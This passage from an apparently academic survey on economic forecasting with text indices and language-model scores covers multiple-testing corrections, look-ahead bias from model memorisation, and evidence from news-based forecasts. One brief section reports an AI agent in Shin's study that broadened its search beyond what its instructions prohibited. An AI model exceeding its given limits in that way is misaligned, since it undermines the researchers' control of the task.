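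| Prices | 0.600 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Six scores are significant without a correction. Only revenue and hiring remain significant under Bonferroni. Holm adds investment, and Benjamini-Hochberg adds demand and wages as well. Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some forms of positive dependence. To cover every form of dependence, the researcher has to divide its p-value thresholds by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is 2.72 for eight tests. Only revenue and hiring are significant after that change.

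Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense for screening a long list of scores, because a few useless ones do limited harm. If the claim is that an index beats the benchmark at some horizon, a single false positive makes the claim wrong, so Bonferroni or Holm is better.

Both can be much too strict when the attempts are similar. Suppose a researcher tests 20 versions of an index against a benchmark, and none is truly better. If their t-statistics have pairwise correlations of 0.9, the largest exceeds about 2.2 only 5 percent of the time. The Bonferroni threshold is 2.8, which is about right for 20 independent versions.

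Halbert White's Reality Check (2000) takes this dependence into account. White designed it for data snooping, which *The Price of Thought* (2026) defines as searching historical data repeatedly until a favourable result appears. For each version $k$, the researcher computes $\bar d_k$, the average reduction in squared error relative to the benchmark over $P$ forecasts. The test statistic is the best result:

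$$V=\max_k\ \sqrt P\,\bar d_k$$

To find out how large $V$ would be by luck, the researcher draws blocks of consecutive quarters from the replay at random, using the same quarters for every version, until there is an artificial sample of the original length. Blocks preserve the correlation between neighbouring quarters, and using the same quarters preserves the correlation between versions. In each artificial sample $b$, the researcher subtracts the original averages, so that no version has a true advantage, and records the best result:

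$$V^*_b=\max_k\ \sqrt P\,(\bar d^{\,*}_{k,b}-\bar d_k)$$

The p-value is the share of artificial samples in which $V^*_b$ is at least as large as $V$. It accounts for the whole search, provided the researcher includes the versions that failed.

Including many very poor versions weakens the Reality Check, because subtracting their averages treats them as if they were as good as the benchmark. An erratic version can then produce the largest $V^*_b$ in many samples even though it had no real chance of being the best. Peter Reinhard Hansen's *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (2005) modifies the test by dividing each average by its standard error, so that erratic versions do not dominate, and by largely removing the influence of versions that did clearly worse than the benchmark. With 36 forecasts, those are versions with t-statistics below about −1.6.

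Like the Diebold-Mariano test, both tests are not valid when the benchmark is a special case of the index model. Kirstin Hubrich and Kenneth West (2010) therefore proposed using the largest Clark-West statistic from a small set of such models and simulating its critical value. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken (2012) addressed the same problem with a bootstrap that keeps the predictors fixed and resamples the errors.

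If the versions are different weightings of the same forecasts, White's and Hansen's tests also have the low power that Frazier and colleagues found in the forecast combination puzzle.

Researchers in finance often use a threshold that depends on the number of attempts. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) applies one such threshold, the deflated Sharpe ratio, to trading strategies that language models discover. The Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's average excess return by its volatility, and the deflated version raises the required ratio with the number of trials and the spread of their results. The same reasoning applies to t-statistics. Among independent versions with no predictive power, the best of 10 has an average t-statistic of 1.5, the best of 100 has 2.5, and the best of 1,000 has 3.2.

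### An AI search with a complete record

All these corrections need a count of the attempts, and most researchers don't keep one. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code can record every attempt automatically. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, used such an agent to study forecast combination. The task was to find a rule for setting the penalties of Diebold and Shin's partially egalitarian lasso, using 23 individual forecasts of euro area GDP growth from the European Central Bank's survey.

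The agent edited one script, ran a fixed evaluation program, kept the change if the error fell, and logged the result. Three separate runs made 661 attempts in total. After the runs finished, Shin added data for 2017 to 2025 and tested each winning method once. The table shows root mean squared errors relative to the simple average, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than the simple average's.

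| Run | Attempts | Search period, 2000–2016 | Later period, 2017–2025 | Later period without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three methods beat the average in the search period. Run 2 cut the error by 49 percent in that period and by 19 percent on later data. Run 3 cut it by 19 percent in the search period, but its error on later data was 9 percent higher than the average's. This reversal could not be predicted from the search-period errors, because run 3's error had been lower than run 1's. None of the later improvements was statistically significant, although a test on 36 quarters has little power.

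The logs also show that the agent widened its own search. Its instructions prohibited combining the lasso with other methods but encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. Run 2 ended with a method that ranked the forecasters and corrected their biases. Counting only the penalty rules in the original plan would have missed most of what the agent tried.

Even a complete log does not provide a valid p-value, because White's and Hansen's tests assume that the list of versions does not depend on the results, and the agent chose each attempt after seeing earlier scores. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) covers tests that remain valid for such adaptive searches, whenever the researcher stops. Shin relies on the later data instead, but warns that the language model may have been trained on information about those years.

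### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, designed to estimate current flu activity faster than official statistics could, is the best-known example of an index that was selected from a huge number of candidates and then failed in use. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, compared 50 million common Google searches with US data on doctor visits for flu-like illness, ranked the searches by fit, and added up the best 45. In Novy-Marx's terms, the index was an equally weighted combination of the best 45 of 50 million candidates.

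The index had an average correlation of 0.97 on held-out data from the 2007–08 season, but it then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google revised it, but in early 2013 its estimate of doctor visits was more than double the official figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that the index had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Extrapolating from two-week-old official data would have been more accurate.

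Lazer and colleagues pointed out that the developers had searched 50 million terms to fit 1,152 data points. Many searches rise every winter whether or not people have the flu, and the developers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand. Testing on another ordinary winter could not reveal which seasonal terms remained, because they would match that winter too. Overfitting was only part of the problem, because Google had also changed its search service in ways that probably led people to make more health-related searches. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

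### What to fix in advance

Preregistration means publishing a study's design before its results exist. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering the choice of model and prompt and reporting every combination tried. For a text index, researchers would also have to specify the source of documents, the scores and their signs, the method for setting weights and penalties, the estimation window and the controls. They would also specify the target and horizon, which GDP release counts as the outcome, the benchmark, the error measure and the statistical test.

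A plan might specify one prompt and model version, equal weights on 14 standardised scores with stated signs, and growth over the next four quarters as the target. The main test could compare the index's squared errors with those of the median professional forecaster from a given date. The researchers could still try other versions, but they would label them as exploratory and correct for the number tried. The plan also needs rules for events that would otherwise force a choice later, such as an extreme quarter like those of 2020 or a company withdrawing the language model.

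Preregistration gives much less protection when an index is tested on past data, because economists already know when the recessions happened and which indicators missed them. Other teams have also tested their own indices on the same quarters, and those attempts aren't included in any single team's plan. The plan is fully binding only for live forecasts, and ten years of those would provide 40 observations, since there is one GDP outcome per quarter.

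## When the language model has already read about the outcome

Jha and colleagues describe their weights as free of look-ahead bias because the regression for each quarter uses only sales and scores from earlier quarters. That restriction doesn't apply to the training data of ChatGPT 3.5, the model that produced the scores. It was trained on text up to September 2021, so when it scored an earnings call from the summer of 2008, its training data already included years of articles about the recession that followed. If those articles affected its choice between "no change" and "decrease", the 2008 score contains information from after 2008, and so do the weights estimated from it.

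Ludwig and colleagues cite Sarkar and Vafa (2024), who asked the language model Llama 2 to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019. More than a quarter of the answers mentioned Covid-19.

Replaying past forecasts can't reveal leakage if the same model scores every quarter and its training data covers all of them. Corrections for multiple attempts don't help either, because they only guard against chance patterns. The relation between a leaked score and the outcome holds throughout the past data and disappears after the training cutoff.

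### Why averaging and weighting don't remove the error

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, write a contaminated prediction as

$$\hat\mu_t=\mu(X_t)+\gamma L_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\mu(X_t)$ is the best prediction from the text and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. $L_t$ measures how much of the outcome the model has memorised, and $\gamma$ measures how far this memory affects its answers. Both lie between 0 and 1.

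Among 2,000 firms in one quarter, part of each firm's surprise is specific to that firm, such as a lost contract, and part is common to all firms, such as a recession. The firm-specific parts largely cancel in the national average, but the common part keeps its full size however many calls are averaged.

Suppose knowledge of a coming recession makes the model answer one step lower for one transcript part in 50. The national economy score then falls by 0.01. Suppose also that shifts like this follow the later surprises in growth and have a standard deviation of 0.01. If firms' scores have a standard deviation of 0.21, the shifts account for about 0.2 percent of their variation, and nobody reading individual transcripts would notice. But the national economy score has a standard deviation of only 0.022, so the same shifts would account for 21 percent of its variation. The score would then have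 a correlation of 0.45 with the surprises in growth even if managers had foreseen nothing.

Weighting by past outcomes can then favour the most contaminated score. Suppose a clean score has a genuine correlation of 0.30 with growth, and a leaked score has a correlation of 0.45 that comes entirely from memory. If the two scores are related only through growth, least squares gives the clean score a weight of 0.24 and the leaked one 0.42. The table shows how well each index forecasts quarters whose outcomes the model has memorised, and how well it forecasts new quarters, where memory contributes nothing.

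| Index | R-squared on remembered quarters | R-squared on new quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score only | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Leaked score only | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Least-squares weights | 0.26 | −0.05 |

The least-squares index looks best on quarters the language model has memorized but does worse than the historical mean on new ones. These figures come from invented correlations and assume a window long enough to ignore estimation error. None of the memory tests in this section measures how much leakage remains in a national average or how much it changes the weights.

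The 14 weights of Jha and colleagues are somewhat protected from leaks because they come from company sales. National movements make up only about 1 percent of the variation in firms' scores, so a leak shared by all firms would hardly affect the weights, though it would still be in the national scores that the weights multiply. The model's memory of individual companies' sales could affect the weights more, by raising the weight on whichever score contains the most of it.

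### What models remember

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked language models for past values of economic and financial series in *The Memorization Problem*. According to Gao and colleagues, the models often reproduced values from before the training cutoff almost exactly, and neither masking the text nor telling the models to respect a historical date prevented this. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o recalled closing levels of the S&P 500 index with an error below 1 percent for dates in its training period and did much worse on later dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a model's forecasting ability can't be established on outcomes it has memorised, because a correct answer could come from either reasoning or recall.

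Models' memory of GDP seems less exact. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) summarises work by Crane and colleagues (2025), who found that models return a mixture of data vintages for real GDP growth. But an approximate memory is enough to bias a score with five possible answers, and it could bring later revisions into a replay that otherwise uses the original figures.

Ludwig and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o had memorized the documents themselves. They gave it the first half of 10,000 descriptions of congressional bills and 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, and it completed 344 bills and 60 headlines word for word. When they told it to ignore everything after the document's date, it completed 330 bills and 73 headlines. It also correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of memory because only 7.4 percent of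 the bills passed, so predicting failure every time would have been correct 92.6 percent of the time.

### The fake date tests

Eliseev and Seleznev tested whether models obey an instruction to ignore later information. They gave three open-weight models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) the current US interest rate, GDP growth and inflation, and asked them to forecast each figure one year ahead. The prompt prohibited using knowledge from the three years before the forecast date or from any time after it. For each of 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, they collected 100 forecasts with the true date and 100 with the same figures but a date in February 2030. If a model ignored the prohibited years, the date should not affect its forecasts.

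Forecasts made under the true date differed clearly from those made under the 2030 date for all three models and all three variables, even after a Bonferroni correction for the 80 dates. The gaps were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. With the figures for November 2008 (growth of 0.8 percent, inflation of 3.7 percent and an interest rate of 1 percent), the forecasts were lower under the true date. Under that date, the models mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession, whereas under the 2030 date they gave more weight to the risk of inflation.

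A model can fail this test without using information from after the forecast date. A forecaster in November 2008 knew that banks were failing, and Kimi-K2's explanations often referred to similar events that fell between the prohibited boundary and the forecast date. In a second test, the boundary was the forecast date itself, and the models failed again. Eliseev and Seleznev interpret this as look-ahead bias, "context bias" or both. Context bias means that the model has detailed background information about past periods that it will lack about new ones, so a replay can overstate how well it will forecast even if it uses no information about later events.

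Some explanations mentioned events after the forecast date. When Qwen3 was prompted to act as a forecaster in August 2008, it cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. The tests therefore show that a prompt such as "based on this text only" is a poor safeguard. They don't measure how much memory affects scores, because these models forecast from three numbers, while a scoring model has up to 2,500 words to read.

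### A statistical test on earnings calls

Gao and colleagues examined text scoring itself, using Llama-3.3-70B, which has training data up to December 2023. They first gave the model only a company's name, its stock ticker and a quarter, and asked whether the company's capital spending rose or fell in that quarter. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They measured recall as the total probability the model gave to "up" and "down", which they call lookahead propensity (LAP).

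They then had the model score 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020 on the same five-step scale that Jha and colleagues use, this time for expected capital spending. The test asks whether the scores predict better where the model remembers more:

$$y_{i,q+2}=\alpha_i+\lambda_q+\varphi\,s_{i,q}+\eta\,\text{LAP}_{i,q+2}+\delta\,(s_{i,q}\times\text{LAP}_{i,q+2})+u_{i,q+2}$$

Here $y$ is firm $i$'s capital spending relative to its assets two quarters after the call, $s$ is the score, and $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_q$ are separate constants for each firm and each quarter. A positive $\delta$ indicates contamination. The estimate of $\delta$ was 0.512 (t-statistic 2.01), and a one-standard-deviation rise in recall increased the score's effect by about 12 percent. For news headlines and next-day stock returns, the corresponding increase was 32 percent (t-statistic 3.64).

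Recall of capital spending was rare. The model gave "up" and "down" a combined probability above one half for only 2.1 percent of firm-quarters, and the yearly average peaked at about 0.05 in 2020, with a second peak in 2008. The low rate is mildly reassuring for company outcomes, but the peaks fall in the two recessions that matter most to a GDP regression.

The interaction was no longer significant after the training cutoff, which Gao and colleagues take as confirmation. But recall was practically zero for every firm in that period, so the sample could hardly have shown any interaction. Companies with heavy press coverage may also be easier to predict from their calls, which could produce a positive $\delta$ without any leakage.

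For a national index, the main limitation is the constants $\lambda_q$, which absorb whatever moves all firms' spending in the same quarter. The test therefore reveals little about an error that all firms share. Removing the constants would not be enough, because a model can probably recall the direction of GDP growth for nearly every past quarter, which would leave too few low-recall quarters for the regression to compare with the rest.

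Filtering out remembered predictions one by one doesn't look promising so far. Roy and colleagues studied membership inference, methods that try to detect whether a model saw a text in training. Across seven fairly small models, the raw scores seemed to identify which models had a given date in their training data. After the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale, accuracy fell to about chance. They also withdrew their earlier claim that filtering improved trading results, partly because they had charged trading costs only to the competing strategies.

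### The condition for a valid test

Ludwig and colleagues derive the condition under which a language model's average error in a sample reflects its true predictive performance:

$$E\left[\sum_r D_r\left(\frac{q_r^{T|D}}{q_r^{T}}-1\right)\ell_r\right]=0$$

$D_r$ is 1 if document $r$ is in the researcher's sample, and $\ell_r$ is the prediction error on it, such as the squared error. $q_r^{T}$ is the probability that the document has its actual training status, either in or out of the training data, and $q_r^{T|D}$ is that probability given that the researcher sampled it. The condition fails if sampled documents are especially likely to have been in the training data and the model predicts especially well on documents it was trained on.

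They give several ways to meet this condition: a researcher can use documents published after the model's weights, documents that were never public, or a random sample from a known collection. The choice has to suit the population the researcher wants to predict. A random sample of calls from 2006 to 2020 meets the condition for that collection, but good results there don't show how well the model will do on calls in 2027. Private documents don't solve the problem for GDP either, because even if a bank's internal notes from 2008 never entered any training data, thousands of articles about the recession did.

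Because a language model may have already read about earlier outcomes, a forecaster is left with documents written after its training. Ludwig and colleagues recommend open models with fixed, published weights, since companies can change closed ones without notice. They cite Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024), who found that the same prompt to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month.

### Removing names and dates

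If the model can't tell which company or period a text is about, it should have more trouble recalling what came next. Jha and colleagues therefore anonymized a random 15 percent of their calls. A small language model rewrote each paragraph with placeholders for names, products, industries, numbers and dates, and a second program removed any names, years and months that remained. They then asked another model, GPT-5-nano, to identify the company, industry and year. It still named the right company for 34.7 percent of the transcripts. They dropped those and had GPT-5-nano score the rest, about 10 percent of the full sample.

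The masked economy score predicted GDP growth one quarter ahead with a t-statistic of 2.61 when the regression also included the credit spread. R-squared was 0.491, almost the same as the original 0.493. The size of the effect is unclear because the published figures are inconsistent. Without the credit spread, the masked score's slope is 0.131 and R-squared is 0.453. A regression with the same other variables and a different score has an R-squared of 0.207, so those variables alone can account for at most that much. To explain the rest with a slope of 0.131, the masked score would need a standard deviation of at least 0.07, but the paper reports 0.017.

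The test makes it less likely that the result depends on recognising companies. For GDP, recognising the period matters more, and the paper doesn't report how often the model guessed the year correctly. A call that describes frozen credit markets and collapsing orders can reveal when it took place even if it mentions no date. The test also covers only the economy score. To learn whether the model's memory affects the 14-score index, the researchers would have to mask the calls, recompute all 14 scores and estimate the weights again.

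Masking also removes useful content. Roy and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues (2025) that this loss can do more harm than the bias, particularly when the procedure removes numbers. If a score forecasts worse after masking, the reason may therefore be that the model can no longer recall the outcome or that the text has lost useful information.

### Models trained only up to a date

A model trained only on text from before 2007 can't have memorized the 2008 recession, provided its developers dated the training text correctly. Several teams have built such models. Gao and colleagues mention one by Kelly and colleagues (2026) with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in date order. Roy and colleagues describe a comparison by He and colleagues (2025), who found that date-limited models predicted stock returns from news about as profitably as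 a much larger conventional model, and concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that setting. Daily stock returns are harder to memorize than recessions, so the finding may not apply to GDP.

These models are much smaller than the leading ones. An index also needs either one early model for the whole period or a series of models. An early model would have to score calls from 2020 even though the word "Covid" was not in its training data. A series of models stays up to date, but each new model may give slightly more optimistic scores than the last, which would add artificial steps to the index. Scoring a sample of calls with both the old and the new model would show the size of each step.

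Jha and colleagues repeated their GDP regressions with GPT-5 mini and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Both economy scores remained significant, but neither model was date-limited, so their agreement with ChatGPT can't rule out that all three models had memorized the outcomes.

The word-list score from the same calls is another useful comparison because a word count can't draw on information about later outcomes. It was not significant in any of the GDP regressions, while the ChatGPT score was. ChatGPT may be better at interpreting the calls, but the same gap would appear if its scores drew on training text about the recessions.

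### Calls from after the training cutoff

Because only 12 quarters of data (2022 to 2024) followed ChatGPT 3.5's training cutoff, Jha and colleagues tested company sales instead of GDP. The score for a firm's own prospects predicted its sales one quarter ahead with a slope of 0.114 and a t-statistic of 5.50, and the relationship remained significant up to four quarters ahead. This is good evidence that the score contains real information about companies.

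The slope was less than half the 0.245 they found for this score over the full period. Gao and colleagues also found a smaller slope after the cutoff for capital spending, 0.230 compared with 0.547, but for news headlines the slope rose from 0.21 to 0.44. These changes don't measure leakage, because economic conditions, samples and some of the controls also differ before and after the cutoff.

The test on later calls doesn't cover the other 13 scores, the weights or GDP. A common error could still inflate the index's fit to GDP before 2021 even if every firm-level result after 2021 is sound. A direct check would be to freeze the weights at their 2021 values, apply them to later calls and compare the resulting GDP forecasts with a benchmark. But with 12 independent quarters, a t-test on a single slope would detect a true R-squared of 0.20 only about a third of the time. Using GDP by sector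 would add observations but not quarters.

An older model has more quarters after its cutoff but may interpret text less well. Llama-3.3-70B had 11 such quarters by the third quarter of 2026. Researchers also need to verify the cutoff. Gao and colleagues did so with 7,806 recall questions about stock prices in 2024, and the model never assigned "up" and "down" a combined probability above 0.0001.

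### Live forecasts

A language model making a live forecast can't recall the outcome, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested live forecasts of 16 US indicators, including GDP, inflation and unemployment. Four AI agents, built on language models from 2025 and given web search, estimated each figure every hour until its official release. The first round covered releases from December 2025 to early May 2026.

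The main score checks how well the estimates predict the stock market's reaction to each release. For every release, the researchers take the gap between the agent's estimate and the consensus of professional economists, convert it into an implied stock return, and compare this with the actual return over 35 minutes around the release. With squared errors summed over all releases, the score is

$$\frac{SS_{\text{consensus}}-SS_{\text{agent}}}{SS_{\text{consensus}}+SS_{\text{agent}}}$$

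so zero means that the agent matched the consensus. The best agent, using GPT-5, scored 0.004, which is statistically a tie. The other three scored below zero. The agents did better than the consensus on production and housing but worse on inflation and consumer demand.

A second round in July and August 2026 compared three agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain agent scored −0.080, one with a financial plug-in scored −0.055, and a team of agents with a separate verifier scored 0.020. The team predicted smaller departures from the consensus and got their direction right 54 percent of the time, while the plain agent did so 38 percent of the time.

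These scores are close to zero partly because of how they are calculated. Stock prices also move for reasons unrelated to the release, so if the surprises in the data explained 10 percent of the variation in returns, even perfect estimates would score only about 0.05. The number of outcomes is also small. GPT-5 placed 1,423 hourly bets in one simulated market for GDP, but all of them depended on the same published figure.

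These agents search for current data, combine it with what they learned in training and forecast a release that is at most a few months away. In a text index, the language model only scores documents, and a regression turns the scores into a forecast, often for several quarters ahead. The live results therefore suggest that language models can estimate current conditions about as well as professionals, but don't test whether scores from earnings calls predict growth, or whether 14 weights are better than equal ones.

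A model that forecasts GDP directly can reproduce the actual figure from memory, while a model that scores calls may only rate those from before a recession slightly more pessimistically. The second error is harder to spot in any single answer, and averaging does not remove it. To test the 14-score index live, researchers would need a preregistered plan and a saved copy of an open-weight model.

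## What text-based indices have added to macroeconomic forecasts

Few researchers have recorded live forecasts from a text index, so most of the evidence on accuracy comes from tests on historical data. The best-documented tests score newspaper articles with word lists, word counts or topic models. These methods handle context worse than a language model does, but they avoid the problem that a language model may have learned in training how a past recession turned out.

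### How much news adds to standard data

Ellingsen and colleagues compared forecasts based on Dow Jones news with forecasts based on the FRED-MD economic indicators. They made nine comparisons per outcome, one for each combination of three horizons and the three months of a quarter in which the forecast was made. For consumption, the best news-based model had the smaller error in seven of the nine, and most of those differences were significant. For investment, the best model used economic indicators in all nine. For GDP, neither source was significantly better. This pattern makes some sense if households learn about the economy from the news, while the professionals who decide on investment have better sources.

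When Ellingsen and colleagues used the tone of the coverage instead of the attention each topic gets, the forecast error for consumption rose by 4 to 12 percent, although they scored tone with a simple word list.

*Forecasting with Economic News* (Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan, 2022) measured tone more carefully. Its program finds a keyword such as "inflation" in a sentence and scores only the words grammatically connected to it, from −1 to 1. The study applied the program to 6.6 million articles from six US newspapers and added up the scores for each of six subjects: the economy, the financial sector, inflation, manufacturing, monetary policy and unemployment. The benchmark used past values of the target and three published indexes that summarise a wide range of economic and financial data. Two of those indexes did not exist in 2002, when the simulated forecasts start, so the benchmark was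 stronger than anything forecasters had at the time.

No single score significantly improved the GDP forecasts. The economy score improved employment forecasts, the financial-sector score improved consumer price forecasts, and the manufacturing score improved industrial production forecasts.

The results for Europe look better. *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* (Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan, 2024) used about 27 million articles from 26 newspapers in Germany, Spain, France, Italy and the UK. Its benchmark included the European Commission's surveys of businesses and consumers as well as official monthly data. In several countries, adding one score to this benchmark cut the mean squared error for GDP by more than 20 percent at some horizons. A 20 percent cut in mean squared error equals a cut of about 11 percent in root mean squared error, the measure most of the other studies use.

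In *Making text count*, Kalamara, Turrell and colleagues (2019) first tested 15 ready-made text scores one at a time, using almost 490,000 articles from the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Daily Mail*. Many of the scores improved on a forecast based on the target's own last value, but most of the gains disappeared once the benchmark also included two factors extracted from 33 economic series.

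They then used the frequencies of up to 9,660 words and phrases as model inputs and estimated the weights over rolling 36-month windows. Nine targets, three newspapers and three horizons gave 81 comparisons for each method. A neural network had a significantly smaller error than the benchmark with factors, at the 10 percent level, in 36 comparisons, ridge regression in 30 and the lasso in one. The lasso seems to have put almost no weight on the text. This fits the earlier argument that many text variables each matter a little, and shows how much a study's conclusion about the value of text can depend on the penalty.

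The table sets out these replays alongside the newspaper study by Ardia and colleagues.

| Study | Text signals | How combined | Target | Benchmark | Test period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellingsen and colleagues | 80 news topics | Lasso, factors or random forest (an average of many decision trees) | US GDP, consumption, investment | Same methods with over 100 indicators | 1996 to early 2020 | Better for consumption, worse for investment, level for GDP |
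| Barbaglia and colleagues, US | 6 scores | One regression per score | US GDP, employment, prices, industrial production | Past values and three economic indexes | 2002–2019 | Some scores help with the monthly targets, none with GDP |
| Barbaglia and colleagues, Europe | 6 scores | One regression per score | GDP in five countries | Past values, monthly data and surveys | 2007–2019 | Squared error over 20% lower at some horizons |
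| Kalamara and colleagues | 15 scores | One at a time | Nine UK series, including GDP | Last value and two factors | To early 2019 | Few consistent gains |
| Kalamara and colleagues | 9,660 terms | Ridge, neural network and others | Same | Same | To early 2019 | Root mean squared error up to about 30% lower |
| Ardia and colleagues | 4,928 sentiment series | Elastic net | US industrial production | Over 100 indicators | 2001–2016 | Root mean squared error 29% lower at nine months, no gain at one |

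The gains can't be ranked by size, because the targets and benchmarks differ too much. Each is also the best result from its study. The 30 percent figure, for instance, is the largest improvement that Kalamara and colleagues report for GDP, unemployment or inflation.

### In-sample results that did and did not last

Both studies by Barbaglia and colleagues report full-sample regressions as well as replays. The next table compares the two kinds of results for some of the scores that looked best in-sample. The last column gives the p-value of a joint test across many horizons. For the European countries, the test covers forecasts made more than 165 days before the GDP release.

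| Target | Score | Full-sample result | Out-of-sample p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP | Financial sector | Significant two to four quarters ahead | 0.92 |
| US GDP | Economy | Significant two to four quarters ahead | 0.65 |
| US employment | Economy | Significant at all horizons | 0.01 |
| US consumer prices | Financial sector | Significant from two months ahead | 0.03 |
| US industrial production | Unemployment | Significant at most horizons | 0.10 |
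| German GDP | Unemployment | Significant one quarter ahead and beyond | 0.08 |
| Spanish GDP | Unemployment | Significant one quarter ahead and beyond | 0.02 |
| French GDP | Financial sector | Significant | 0.04 |
| Italian GDP | Monetary policy | Significant | 0.01 |
| UK GDP | Financial sector | Significant | 0.48 |

The two US scores that seemed to predict GDP over forty years did not improve the forecasts for 2002 to 2019. The relation may still be real, since a test on 72 quarters can easily miss a modest effect. But a researcher who had only the full-sample results would have expected much better forecasts. The published GDP results for the earnings-call index of Jha and colleagues are all in-sample, so they don't yet show whether the index improves forecasts.

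In the European replay, 8 of the 30 score-country pairs were significant at the 5 percent level at these longer horizons. If the scores had no predictive value, an average of 1.5 pairs would be significant by chance. However, the pairs are far from independent, because the countries went through the same crises and their scores for inflation and monetary policy moved together.

### Early in the quarter, and in crises

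Text seems to help most before official data for the period exist. In Europe, the gains came mainly one to four quarters ahead and shrank as the release date approached. Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in nowcasts of consumption (forecasts for the current quarter). The error of their best nowcasts from economic indicators was about 20 percent smaller in the third month of the quarter than in the first, because more data had come in. The news-based nowcasts hardly improved, so their advantage was largest early in the quarter.

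*Nowcasting Euro area GDP with news sentiment* (Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz, 2024) reached the same conclusion using 15 European newspapers. The study covers the financial crisis and the pandemic. Newspaper text was especially helpful early in the quarter, before other indicators were available.

These results do not show that text improves long-range forecasts. Compared with a sensible benchmark, the news index of Kwon and colleagues barely improved forecasts 24 months ahead. They point out that a news index may follow the economy closely just because newspapers report official statistics. Such an index would add little to a model that already includes those statistics.

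Gains are also concentrated in certain periods. Most of the improvement that Kalamara and colleagues found came during the financial crisis. In Spain, France and Italy, the scores helped mostly during the recessions. Barbaglia and colleagues' US scores improved GDP forecasts around 2004, in the Great Recession and in 2015 and 2016, but not consistently in between.

This can be read favourably, because forecast errors do the most damage in a crisis, and a newspaper can report a bank failure months before any statistic reflects it. Text also covers subjects that the standard surveys leave out. The European Commission's surveys have no indicator for the financial sector or monetary policy, and text scores on both subjects helped to forecast GDP in some countries even when the benchmark included those surveys. Scoring another subject also costs far less than adding a question to a survey.

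One reason for scepticism is that the studies cover different countries but all include the same 2008 financial crisis, so five successes in 2008 are much closer to one independent success than to five. Researchers also chose their subjects and word lists after the crisis. The best single score in the UK study came from a financial-stability dictionary published in 2017. Kalamara and colleagues think it unlikely that the dictionary's words, such as "sluggish", reflect hindsight, but they take more seriously the possibility that it did well because so much of the variation in their sample comes from the financial crisis.

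The scores that improve forecasts also differ by country. Scores for monetary policy help in Spain and Italy, those for unemployment in Spain and France, and those for the financial sector in France. Barbaglia and colleagues suggest that local concerns could explain this, but so could chance, and it is easy to find an explanation after seeing the results. The timing pattern seems more trustworthy than the findings about which subjects help, because it appears in several studies and has an obvious cause.

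### Professional forecasters as the benchmark

Most of these studies compare text-based forecasts with those from a statistical model. Ellingsen and colleagues also compared their best news-based forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the survey had the smaller error for every outcome, horizon and month. The news-based error was 13 to 39 percent larger for GDP, 38 to 54 percent larger for investment and 9 to 20 percent larger for consumption, though most of the consumption differences were not significant. Models with standard indicators did about as badly against the survey on GDP, so the larger GDP errors are not specific to news.

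Professional forecasters read newspapers too, and they can react to an event that has no precedent in the data. Most of the survey's advantage in nowcasting consumption came from the Great Recession. This complicates the claim that text is most valuable in a crisis, because a news-based model can beat other models in those quarters and still be less accurate than the forecasters. News might still improve the survey's forecasts, but Ellingsen and colleagues did not test combining the two.

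### Scores from language models

Language models should produce better scores, and some recent results are encouraging. SUERF's *GDP nowcasting power of PMI news releases using ChatGPT* summarises a European Central Bank study that used ChatGPT to score press releases on purchasing managers' surveys. The scores improved nowcasts of euro area GDP by around 20 percent on average, except in the two most recent years.

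That exception matters because the most recent years are also the least likely to be covered by the model's training data. If the model had memorized earlier outcomes, the results would show this pattern. They would also show it if the economy had changed, or if the benchmark happened to do well in those two years, which contain only eight GDP outcomes. The same doubt applies to the results of Kwon and colleagues, who used GPT-5 mini to score articles going back to 2000.

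A July 2026 review by Mavillonio and colleagues concludes that word lists remain strong baselines and that newer language models increasingly improve predictions where context matters. The team's own sentiment indices cover only 2025, so they can't yet be used to test this on GDP. The live evaluation by Zhao and colleagues avoids the problem of models remembering outcomes from their training data, but its AI agents forecast the figures directly rather than through an index, and at best they matched professional economists. No replay or live test has yet shown a weighted index of language-model scores clearly beating a strong benchmark for GDP on outcomes the model could not have known.

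### Estimated and equal weights on the same scores

Measuring what the weights contribute requires combining the same scores once with estimated weights and once with equal weights. Of these studies, only the one by Ardia and colleagues made this comparison. Its results favoured separately estimated weights at long horizons, but the underlying model was unstable.

The US study by Barbaglia and colleagues comes closest otherwise. They averaged the forecasts from six regressions, each with one score, and compared this with a lasso that chose among all six scores at once. These are the p-values against the benchmark without text:

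| Target | Average of six forecasts | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.143 | 0.675 |
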